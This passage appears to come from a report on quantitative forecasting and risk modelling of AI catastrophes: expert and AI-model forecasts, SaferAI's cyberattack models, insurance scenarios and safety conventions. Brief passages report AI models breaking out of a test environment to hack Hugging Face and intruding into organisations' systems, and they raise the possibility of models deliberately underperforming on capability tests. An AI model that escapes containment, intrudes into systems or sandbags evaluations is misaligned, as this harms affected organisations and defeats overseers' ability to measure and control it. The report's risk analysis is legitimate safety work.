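| FRI's expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| FRI's expert panel, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| FRI's expert panel, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' long-range forecasts are lower in 2026 than in 2022, but the two groups contained different people, so this does not show that anyone became less worried. The conditional forecasts are useful to readers with their own views on AI progress. Someone sure that progress will be rapid should compare their estimate for 2030 with the panel's 1%, not its 0.3%.

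### Why one study gives 21.5% and the other 0.3%

The Delphi study's highest figure is about 70 times the FRI panel's estimate for 2030, even though it covers only one category of risk and the FRI question covers every way AI could cause a catastrophe.

| | Delphi study | FRI's expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society | Over 10% of people die within five years |
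| Scenario | No additional measures against AI risks | Whatever the expert expects to happen |
| Respondents | Specialists in AI risks, each rating their own areas | A standing panel of AI experts |
| Answer format | 100 points divided among five levels of harm | Probability of one event |
| Summary | Arithmetic mean | Median |
| Result for 2030 | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk | 0.3% |

The definition of catastrophe probably matters most. FRI's threshold of 10% of humanity is more than 800 million deaths, at least 800 times the number in the Delphi definition, and financial damage alone does not count. FRI also asked its panel about a smaller event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median probability of such an event by 2050 was 62%, 31 times the panel's figure for a catastrophe by the same year.

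Because the experts in the Delphi study rated harm over five years, many smaller losses could also add up to its financial threshold without a single large disaster. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to FRI. Five years at that rate would total nearly $105 billion. An expert who expected AI to be involved in most cybercrime could reasonably consider a catastrophic loss quite likely.

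The scenario explains less of the gap. When the Delphi experts assumed that companies and governments would make practical efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, a factor of less than two.

The choice of respondents could matter more. In the 2022 tournament, the probability AI experts gave for a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times as high as the one superforecasters gave. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists may be most worried about their own subject. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form.

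The remaining differences are in how the researchers collected and combined the answers. A person who divides 100 points among five boxes may put five in the last one just to acknowledge that the worst could happen, which counts as a 5% probability. The highest estimates then have a large effect on the arithmetic mean but very little on FRI's median.

The two results are therefore compatible. One person could believe both that AI has a 20% chance of causing $100 billion in losses by 2030 and that it has a 0.3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. But a regulator who set a limit on "catastrophic risk" without defining it could use one study to show that AI far exceeded the limit and the other to show that it fell below it.

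### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a more specific event, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

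At 0.3% a year, such an epidemic would happen on average about once in 330 years, and at 1.5% about once in 67 years. The study also covered safeguards, including a requirement to screen customers and orders for suspicious requests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that two safeguards together brought the forecast back close to its original level.

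These comparisons may be more reliable than the probabilities. If the experts overestimated every risk by a factor of ten, the true figures would be 0.03% and 0.15%, but the new abilities would still make an epidemic five times as likely. Comparisons of limiters for an infusion pump have the same advantage. The experts could still be wrong about the factor of five, and nobody has observed enough of these epidemics to check it.

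### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which asks AI models for the same kinds of forecasts. At launch it used four models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). AIRO publishes the median of the four models' probabilities.

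AIRO's first forecasts put the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times the expert panel's 2%, but the models' forecasts also varied, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

Models can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue, so AIRO can cover many dates and levels of harm. It also includes forecasts for a scenario in which AI improves faster than expected. The ensemble's forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high when the models assumed faster progress over the next six months.

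The four forecasts are not independent, however. The models were trained on much of the same text, and their web searches may turn up earlier forecasts, including those of FRI's own panel. FRI chooses the models that score highest on an index of general ability, so the median could also change from week to week because a new model has joined the group rather than because the world has become more dangerous.

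### What a good forecasting record shows

The main reason the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives for trusting AIRO is that AI models have become good forecasters. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems matched the accuracy of superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. The benchmark includes questions about economic data, share prices and events that people bet on in prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compared the AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, mostly working alone.

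This dispute matters little for catastrophes, because even a perfect record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of how well a forecaster judges very rare events. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and a forecaster says 1%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster scores 0.01², or 0.0001, while a forecast of the true probability would have scored almost zero. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an ordinary event that then happens scores 0.09. Exaggerating the rare danger a hundredfold therefore has almost no effect on the forecaster's average.

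The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, calculated how many forecasts it would take to notice that a forecaster overestimates small probabilities. They imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to reliably identify the better forecaster with the Brier score, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, another common measure of accuracy.

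Researchers could detect the bias much faster by asking only about rare events. If a forecaster gave 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none happened, the 3/n rule would suggest that 1% was too high. It would be harder to find 300 events that resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough for the result to apply to forecasts of one.

The best available evidence on calibration comes from the 2022 tournament. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate, but extending existing trends worked about as well.

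Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. FRI found no significant correlation between how accurate people were on these questions and how much long-term risk they expected, so the experts' better accuracy does not show that they are also right about the danger. For the same reason, using Cooke's method to weight the forecasters by their short-term accuracy would not have favoured either camp.

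The known biases also do not show whether the forecasts of catastrophe are too high or too low. People tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, according to research cited in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022), and this would make the forecasts too high. Underestimating AI progress would make them too low, since FRI's panel expects more risk if progress is rapid.

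### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does, or to a reliable theory. Astronomers can use both for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. AI forecasters, they argue, have neither and can rely only on personal judgement. Those judgements varied widely in the 2022 tournament, where a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter of superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower.

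They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages high estimates because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster unsure between 0.01% and 1% therefore has a reason to choose the higher figure.

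Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess does not provide one. They do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, but they prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or small.

Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities can be useful for policy even when events are rare or unique. One of Hickman's arguments is that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. This argument is weak for extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecasts, but it is good for benchmark scores or cybercrime losses.

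Replacing the numbers with words also has drawbacks. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of political events became less accurate when the researchers converted them into verbal phrases or a few broad categories. Jeffrey Friedman, one of those colleagues, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that numerical precision helped most with very rare events such as mass atrocities. Forecasters of mass atrocities, however, have many past cases to learn from.

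A government that ignores the forecasts still has to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. If AI has a 1% chance of killing 800 million people, the expected number of deaths is 8 million, compared with 80,000 if the chance is 0.01%. Inexpensive measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents, could be worthwhile in either case, so they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that help under any estimate. That preference is much less helpful for deciding whether to halt the training of a new model, which might be sensible at 1% and far too costly at 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want the restriction, whereas someone more afraid of an irreversible disaster would put it on the developer.

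Some decisions do not depend on settling the disagreement. FRI asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, although the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see a role for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which researchers can check within a few years. Narayanan helped introduce FRI's expert panel, and many of the panel's monthly questions call for such forecasts.

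## Building quantitative risk models of AI harm

Analysts can split a catastrophe into steps, estimate each step separately and combine the estimates by arithmetic, instead of asking experts for the probability of the whole catastrophe. In December 2025 SaferAI, the French non-profit that scored the developers' safety frameworks, published a method for this and used it to model nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model produces an expected loss in dollars per year, which a regulator could compare with a limit on risk.

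### Trees and networks

A fault tree starts with a bad outcome, such as a stolen customer database, and traces back to the combinations of events that could cause it. An event tree starts with an early event, such as an employee opening a malicious email, and traces what might happen next. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, the first large-scale use of both methods was a 1975 study of reactor safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

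If an attack needs two steps, its chance of success is the chance that the first step succeeds multiplied by the chance that the second succeeds once the first has. If either of two methods is enough, the attack fails only when both fail. Suppose a criminal can get into a network by tricking an employee, which works 20% of the time, or by exploiting a software flaw, which works 30% of the time. If the criminal can try both and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. If a failed attempt would alert the company, the criminal has to choose one method and succeeds at most 30% of the time.

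Simple trees work poorly when one cause affects several branches. A skilled attacker, for example, is more likely to succeed at every step. A Bayesian network, the kind of diagram Brookhaven used for nuclear software, can show that the attacker's skill affects every step, but analysts must then estimate more probabilities. A step that depends on five yes-or-no conditions can need 32 probabilities, one for each combination.

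### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes SaferAI's method. Analysts first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks gave 560 combinations. They kept a few that were realistic, mostly had historical precedents, and seemed likely to become more dangerous with AI.

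They then split the risk in each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They divide the probability of success further into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of AI. But a detailed model can omit routes that an expert judging the whole attack would have allowed for, and two experts may imagine different ways of completing the same step.

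The third step is to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. The analysts use crime statistics and past cases, and a specialist reviews the results. To test this review, they falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one specialist, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, though they tested only one person.

Next, they choose a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do. The cyberattack models use two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. It doesn't rank its tasks by difficulty, so SaferAI had an AI model rank them.

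In the fifth step, experts estimate how much AI would change each factor. They imagine an AI system that can reliably do every task up to a certain difficulty, and estimate how likely an attacker with full access to it would be to complete a given step of the attack. They answer in two rounds under the IDEA protocol, giving a range and a best guess each time. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert makes 50 estimates per round for a single scenario.

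Finally, a computer simulation combines the estimates. Each run picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Many runs together give a distribution of losses. Using one expert per run matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others.

### One chain, from break-in to ransom

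One model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) concerns criminals who break into a small company's network, steal and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom. The company has 75 to 250 employees, and the attackers are a group of about ten people with around $1 million. The table takes some figures from the paper and from the headlines of articles it cites. The values for the other steps are invented, so the total is an illustration and not SaferAI's estimate.

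| Factor | Value without AI | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | SaferAI's report |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | Invented |
| Getting into the network | 50% | Invented |
| Running malicious code | 80% | Invented |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 50% | Invented |
| Spreading to other computers | 56% | Article reporting that defenders stop 44% of attacks here |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | Invented |
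| Getting the victim to pay | 29% | Article reporting that 71% of victims refuse |
| Average ransom | $100,000 | SaferAI's report |

Multiplying the six percentages gives a 2.6% chance that an attempt earns a ransom. The 200 groups make 10,000 attempts a year, so they collect about 260 ransoms, worth $26 million. (This leaves out other costs to the victims, such as restoring their systems.)

Now suppose that AI raises the chance of getting into the network from 50% to 75% and of gaining an administrator's powers from 50% to 60%. It also lets each group make twice as many attempts and attracts 50 more groups. The yearly loss is then 1.5 × 1.2 × 2 × 1.25 = 4.5 times as high, or $117 million, although no single change more than doubles it. A capability test that covered only breaking into networks would measure only the 1.5-fold increase.

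The result is also sensitive to the baseline data. The report also cites an article by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, which says only that less than half of recorded attacks led to a payment. If the true share were 45% instead of 29%, the loss without AI would be about $40 million instead of $26 million. Murray and colleagues say sources often give widely different values for the same statistic, and that attackers and victims both have reasons to keep quiet about failures.

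### What the nine models show

The attackers in the nine scenarios range from an amateur who alters invoices to a government's best hackers. The last column shows whether expected loss rises or falls when attackers have the best AI available in October 2025.

| Attacker | Target | Attack | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Smaller firms and regional banks | Deceptive emails and altered invoices | Up |
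| One to three criminals | Organisations with sensitive data, such as clinics | Data theft using bought passwords | Up |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell | Up |
| Crime syndicate | Banks, retailers and telecoms companies | Flooding a service with traffic | Up |
| Crime syndicate | Small firms | Ransomware | Up |
| Crime syndicate | Large firms | Ransomware | Down |
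| Leading hacking organisation | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Up |
| Leading hacking organisation | Large electricity company | Sabotage | Up |
| Top unit of a leading state | Weapons and aerospace company | Espionage | Down |

The amateur scenario had the largest relative increase, but AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. In some scenarios it mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mainly raised their chance of success or the damage they caused.

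Murray and colleagues also estimated the risk from an AI system that could do every task in both benchmarks, and found it much higher still. This estimate may now be the more relevant one, because the systems they treated as current could find only a few of the flaws in BountyBench, but by September 2026 OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was at the company's Critical level in cybersecurity.

The ranges around these estimates are wide, and they mostly get wider as the AI becomes more capable. In the model of ransomware against small firms, the distribution from the human experts was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile, so a few very high draws had a large effect on the estimated increase. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

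### Experts played by an AI model

SaferAI used human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one of its nine risk models, which covered ransomware against small firms. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five experts with different backgrounds, such as someone who tests companies' defences by attacking them. A human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

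SaferAI ran both panels on the small-firm scenario to compare them. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the human figure. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

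This does not show that the human experts were right. One of them, apparently without noticing, gave a value for attacks with AI that was only a third of the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. To match the human panel's answers to AI's ability in 2025, the report also uses a BountyBench task that it ranks 13th in difficulty in one place and 16th in another. A task ranked 16th would be too hard for that AI, so the human estimate for 2025 may be too high. But this discrepancy cannot explain why the human panel also gave much higher estimates for AI that could do every task.

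The way SaferAI averages ranges probably helped produce the two falls in risk. For quantities, it calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. Suppose the baseline ransom from a large firm has a best guess of $1 million and a range from almost zero to $20 million. The average is about $4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at $1 million but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $2 million, the average drops to $1.1 million. The model then shows a large fall in risk, although the expert's best guess has not changed.

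Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts did narrow skewed ranges in this way. They also cite the simulated experts' view that AI tools in 2025 could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The falls are weak evidence for that view, though it may be true. The narrowing also affected individual factors in other scenarios, so some of the seven increases may be too small.

All five simulated experts were the same AI model with different instructions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people would be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the personas may have been too similar. They argue that simulated experts need only match human forecasters to be useful, because using them makes it practical to produce thousands of estimates. That is a good argument for using simulated experts once there are enough outcomes to check their estimates against.

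### Measuring cost, or using broad bands

Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) avoid estimating most of these probabilities by measuring the resources an attack requires. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez's team used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose representative attacks, and asked experts which steps were bottlenecks, meaning steps that took at least 10% of the attacker's resources. The team then measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps.

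Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work: 50 to find a flaw, 42 to write code that exploits it and 8 for other tasks. An AI system that halves the time to find a flaw saves 25 days, while one that does all the other tasks saves 8. A developer can use this comparison to see where safeguards would matter most without guessing how many criminals there are. But the saving does not measure risk, because cutting the work by 25% might lead to many more attacks or hardly any. A regulator therefore could not compare it with a limit on expected harm.

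Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities to costs because probabilities apply to more kinds of risk, and because adding up costs means converting time, money and knowledge into one unit. They concede that cost may be a simpler measure of how much AI helps.

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) keep probabilities but make them less precise. They adapt nuclear-style risk assessment to start from the AI system instead of a list of known attacks. Assessors review the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace routes to harm forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. According to Murray and colleagues, the probability of a harmful scenario is then the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm.

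Assessors place their estimates in bands that span factors of ten or more. A band reflects the uncertainty better than a figure such as 3.7%, but multiplying the estimates widens the band. If each of the three probabilities could be anywhere in a tenfold band, their product could be anywhere in a thousandfold band. An estimate that rough might be enough to separate a negligible risk from an intolerable one, but not to decide whether a safeguard that halves the risk is worth adopting.

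Starting from the system makes it easier to notice unprecedented dangers, but Murray and colleagues think the number of scenarios could become overwhelming. Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and defensible, but their report is not an independent review of either approach, because Wisakanto is one of its 11 authors and four others work at SaferAI.

### Asking insurers to price imagined disasters

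SaferAI starts mostly from past attacks. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to cover disasters that have not yet happened. One team would write detailed scenarios, and insurers would separately estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups would repeat this regularly and learn from each other's work. Keeping them separate should make it harder for whoever writes a vivid scenario to also decide how likely it is.

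Carpenter and colleagues sort possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Writing scenarios moves some disasters from the third group to the second. Someone who counted only past AI catastrophes would put the yearly loss at zero. If writers described ten different disasters, and insurers gave each a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and a cost of $100 billion, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year. With chances of 1 in 100,000, it would be $10 million. Scenarios therefore replace a misleading zero, but how much they improve the estimate depends on the insurers' judgement.

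Terrorism insurance offers a precedent for these models. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government agreed to share the largest losses with insurers. Since 2016 the Treasury has also collected data from them every year, including estimates of what an imaginary attack would cost. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium-137 over Atlanta, and the instructions give the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes the 2026 scenario, in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.

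Taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of those required to respond do so. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run. The estimated losses for one case, an attack on nuclear power plants, were more than $240 billion.

This is good evidence that insurers can estimate the cost of an event they have never seen, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate its probability, because the scenarios cover only the losses if the attack happens. A $240 billion loss adds $240 million to the expected yearly cost if its probability is 1 in 1,000 per year, but only $2.4 million if it is 1 in 100,000. Applied to AI, the existing exercise would therefore estimate the severity of a disaster but not its probability. Carpenter and colleagues argue that it would also calm exaggerated fears, since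 underwriters give less weight to implausible disasters, but insurers would then have to judge likelihood as well as cost.

Detail makes a scenario easy to cost, but it also makes the scenario almost certain not to happen exactly as written. For example, a car bomb at a particular corner in Atlanta has a negligible probability, so insurers who wanted a useful estimate would have to price a class of similar attacks.

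Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster, unlike most terrorist attacks, might be global and set off other disasters. But they argue that insurers already know how to estimate the cost of the damage from an epidemic or a cloud failure, whatever causes it, and that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. They also value the scenarios for prompting governments to think about countermeasures, which would be useful even if the loss estimates were poor.

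Insurers are wary of covering AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, calls for government policies to help build a market for AI insurance. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that losses could be correlated because so many companies depend on a few AI models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year and very rarely more than 20. If one fault hits every client at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average annual payout is the same, but many insurers could not survive a $1 billion loss. GovAI still thinks that cover worth billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

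### Rare losses that dominate the average

An average can depend almost entirely on events that nobody has seen. Suppose a cyberattack costs $100,000 in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and $10 billion in the remaining one. The average cost is about $1.1 million, and over 90% of it comes from the extreme case. Someone who studied 5,000 attacks would have a 61% chance of seeing no such case, and might then confidently estimate the average at $100,000.

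SaferAI's experts face this problem when they estimate the average damage from an attack. In principle the average includes rare disasters, but people find it hard to account for these intuitively. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates the total risk if extreme losses are common enough to matter, and they recommend modelling such losses separately. They also suggest that decision-makers might prefer the probability that losses exceed a certain amount. This probability is usually more useful for catastrophes, because a government can absorb many small frauds more easily than one attack with the same total cost.

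### Steps that depend on each other

Suppose an attack has five steps, each of which succeeds against half of all companies. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. If half the companies have terrible security and the other half have excellent security, it could succeed 50% of the time.

SaferAI reduces this error by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. An expert who knows that the attacker is already inside the network should take into account that its defences are probably weak. But the models leave out some other connections. If AI doubles the success rate of an attack, the crime pays better and more groups may take it up. If the number of groups grew by half, the risk would triple instead of doubling. Experts may allow for this when they estimate the number of groups, but the model does not link the two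 factors. Murray and colleagues say they left out such links to keep the calculation manageable.

Murray and colleagues are more concerned about errors in the capability tests. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs badly, every estimate based on its score will be too low at once. The simulated ranges do not include this possibility, which they expect would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if it were added.

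### Attacks missing from the model

According to Jackson and colleagues, classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can identify most of the ways a system could fail. This is reasonable for a reactor but much less so for general-purpose AI, which people use for almost anything. Analysts can add a small probability to each step to account for routes they have not thought of, but Murray and colleagues set this probability to zero for simplicity.

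SaferAI admits that its choice of scenarios favours familiar attacks. In December 2025 it argued that this was acceptable for the next 12 months, because new kinds of attack would probably make up a small part of the risk. In that period, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that Claude had got into three organisations' systems. All nine of SaferAI's scenarios have a human attacker, so none covers these incidents. The damage was probably small compared with ordinary cybercrime, so the argument may still hold for total losses, but it is less convincing as a guide to how a catastrophe might begin.

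Adding up the nine expected losses would not give the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks either. To make each scenario specific enough to estimate, SaferAI had to leave out similar attacks by other groups or on other targets. To compare the total with a limit, a regulator would need many more models or a defensible way to scale up from the nine.

### From a benchmark to a real attack

The largest estimated increase was for the amateur who deceives people by email, yet neither benchmark tests deception. The simulated experts had to infer from hacking tasks how well an AI system would write a convincing message. The human panel had similar difficulty with ransom negotiations. Some members thought an AI system good at hacking would also be persuasive, while others said newer training methods could improve technical skills without improving writing.

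Even for technical steps, a benchmark score is hard to translate. SaferAI's experts imagine an AI system that can do all tasks up to some difficulty and none beyond it, but real systems are more uneven. In the best BountyBench result available to Murray and colleagues, an OpenAI system found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so Murray and colleagues treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws. It had found only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones.

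Some obstacles to crime have little to do with technical skill. One expert pointed out that LockBit, a ransomware gang, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others said a gang needs a reputation before victims take its threats seriously. A better AI system would not remove these obstacles, although some experts thought new groups could manage without joining an established gang.

The risk models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not improve in response. Murray and colleagues justify the first assumption by noting that people can still get around the safeguards on leading AI models, and the second by arguing that attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders do. Both assumptions can make a large difference to the results. In the ransomware example, AI raised the yearly loss from $26 million to $117 million. If safeguards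 kept nine in ten groups from using AI, the loss would be only about $35 million.

Comparing people's success at an attack with and without AI would be more direct, and Murray and colleagues agree that it would provide better evidence. But such trials are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one with a government's best hackers. Trials also cover only existing AI systems, whereas the benchmark method can produce an estimate for a more capable one.

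### Checking the answers

Unlike a weather forecast, most of SaferAI's estimates cannot be checked against what happened, because nobody can observe the outcome. Victims seldom know whether an attacker used AI, and the model's "no AI" scenario describes a world that no longer exists. Comparing estimates from human and simulated experts can reveal errors, but as Murray and colleagues say, both could be wrong.

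They suggest publishing predictions before controlled trials of AI-assisted hacking, then comparing them with the results. They also think security companies could detect some of the larger effects. One of their ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI can do every BountyBench task. If AI reaches that level and the rise does not appear, that would be a reason to revise the model.

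Smaller effects would be hard to detect. Ransomware payments fell by 36% in a single year, according to the same Chainalysis article, so a 20% increase due to AI could easily go unnoticed, though a tenfold increase would be much harder to miss. AI, criminals' methods and companies' defences are also changing at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused any change in losses.

No catastrophe has happened so far. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk, but a few years without an attack make that limit very loose. A few years of real data can therefore correct a model of ordinary ransomware but leave a model of a biological attack almost untested. If the ransomware model proved accurate, that would be some evidence that the method works, but no evidence that experts had chosen the right numbers for the biological attack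 model.

Murray and colleagues defend publishing numbers despite their uncertainty, partly because numbers make disagreements easier to spot. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" might not notice that they disagree. If they give estimates, and one expects AI to double the number of ransomware gangs while the other expects no change, they know what they disagree about and can look for evidence on that point.

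Jackson and colleagues agree that the field needs quantitative methods and that no existing discipline can supply them alone. They leave open how to structure the models, how many scenarios to include, how to combine different kinds of evidence and how to validate the results. They also ask who should build and check the models, since a developer has the best information about its AI system and the strongest interest in a low estimate. They call for independent evaluation, disclosure at different levels of detail, and institutions to keep the models up to date. The EU's code of practice already tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that experts have not agreed on what that is.

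## Whether the software conventions carry over to frontier AI

Quantitative models of AI harm still require numbers that nobody has. A developer could fill the gaps the way an infusion pump manufacturer does, by assuming that the software fails, ranking risks by severity alone, or designing for the worst case. These conventions work for an infusion pump because four conditions hold, but a frontier AI model meets each of them only in part.

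| Condition | Convention that depends on it most | Infusion pump | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined use | All of them | Delivering drugs at a set rate | Almost any task, including ones the developer forbids |
| Severity grades that separate systems | Severity-only ranking | Minor injury to death | Top grade for nearly every model |
| Independent external risk controls | Assuming failure | A hardware limiter | Mostly filters and training, with some outside checks |
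| A known list of harms | Worst-case analysis | Four broad kinds of danger | Open-ended |

### A defined use

Khlaaf considers the risk of general-purpose models intractable to assess until someone specifies what the models are for. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from self-driving cars, which describes the conditions in which a system's designers expect it to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. For an AI model, assessors would describe the field of use, the users, how they access the model and the assets at risk, then assess each use separately. Khlaaf lists 17 fields, from law to defence.

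The software conventions should work well for a company that builds a product on a frontier model. A hospital that uses a model to check drug doses can say who will use it, how a wrong answer could harm a patient and which pharmacist should catch the mistake. The model is then one component of a system much like a medical pump, so the conventions need little change. The model's developer has a harder task because it cannot foresee what every customer will build, and attackers will ignore any limits on use. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

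A good reply to this objection is that a developer assessing a catastrophic risk needs to describe only the uses of a model that could cause the catastrophe. "Helping a novice make a known biological weapon" is about as specific as "delivering too much insulin", and developers already set capability thresholds with descriptions like this. The reply fails only for catastrophes that nobody has thought to describe.

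### Severity grades and tolerable risk

Severity ranking is useful in aviation because some failures, such as losing the flight controls, are catastrophic and others, such as losing the passengers' films, are not. Nearly all frontier models would get the top grade, since each could plausibly contribute to some catastrophe. Developers would then have to be as careful as possible with nearly every model, and the grades would not help them divide a limited budget.

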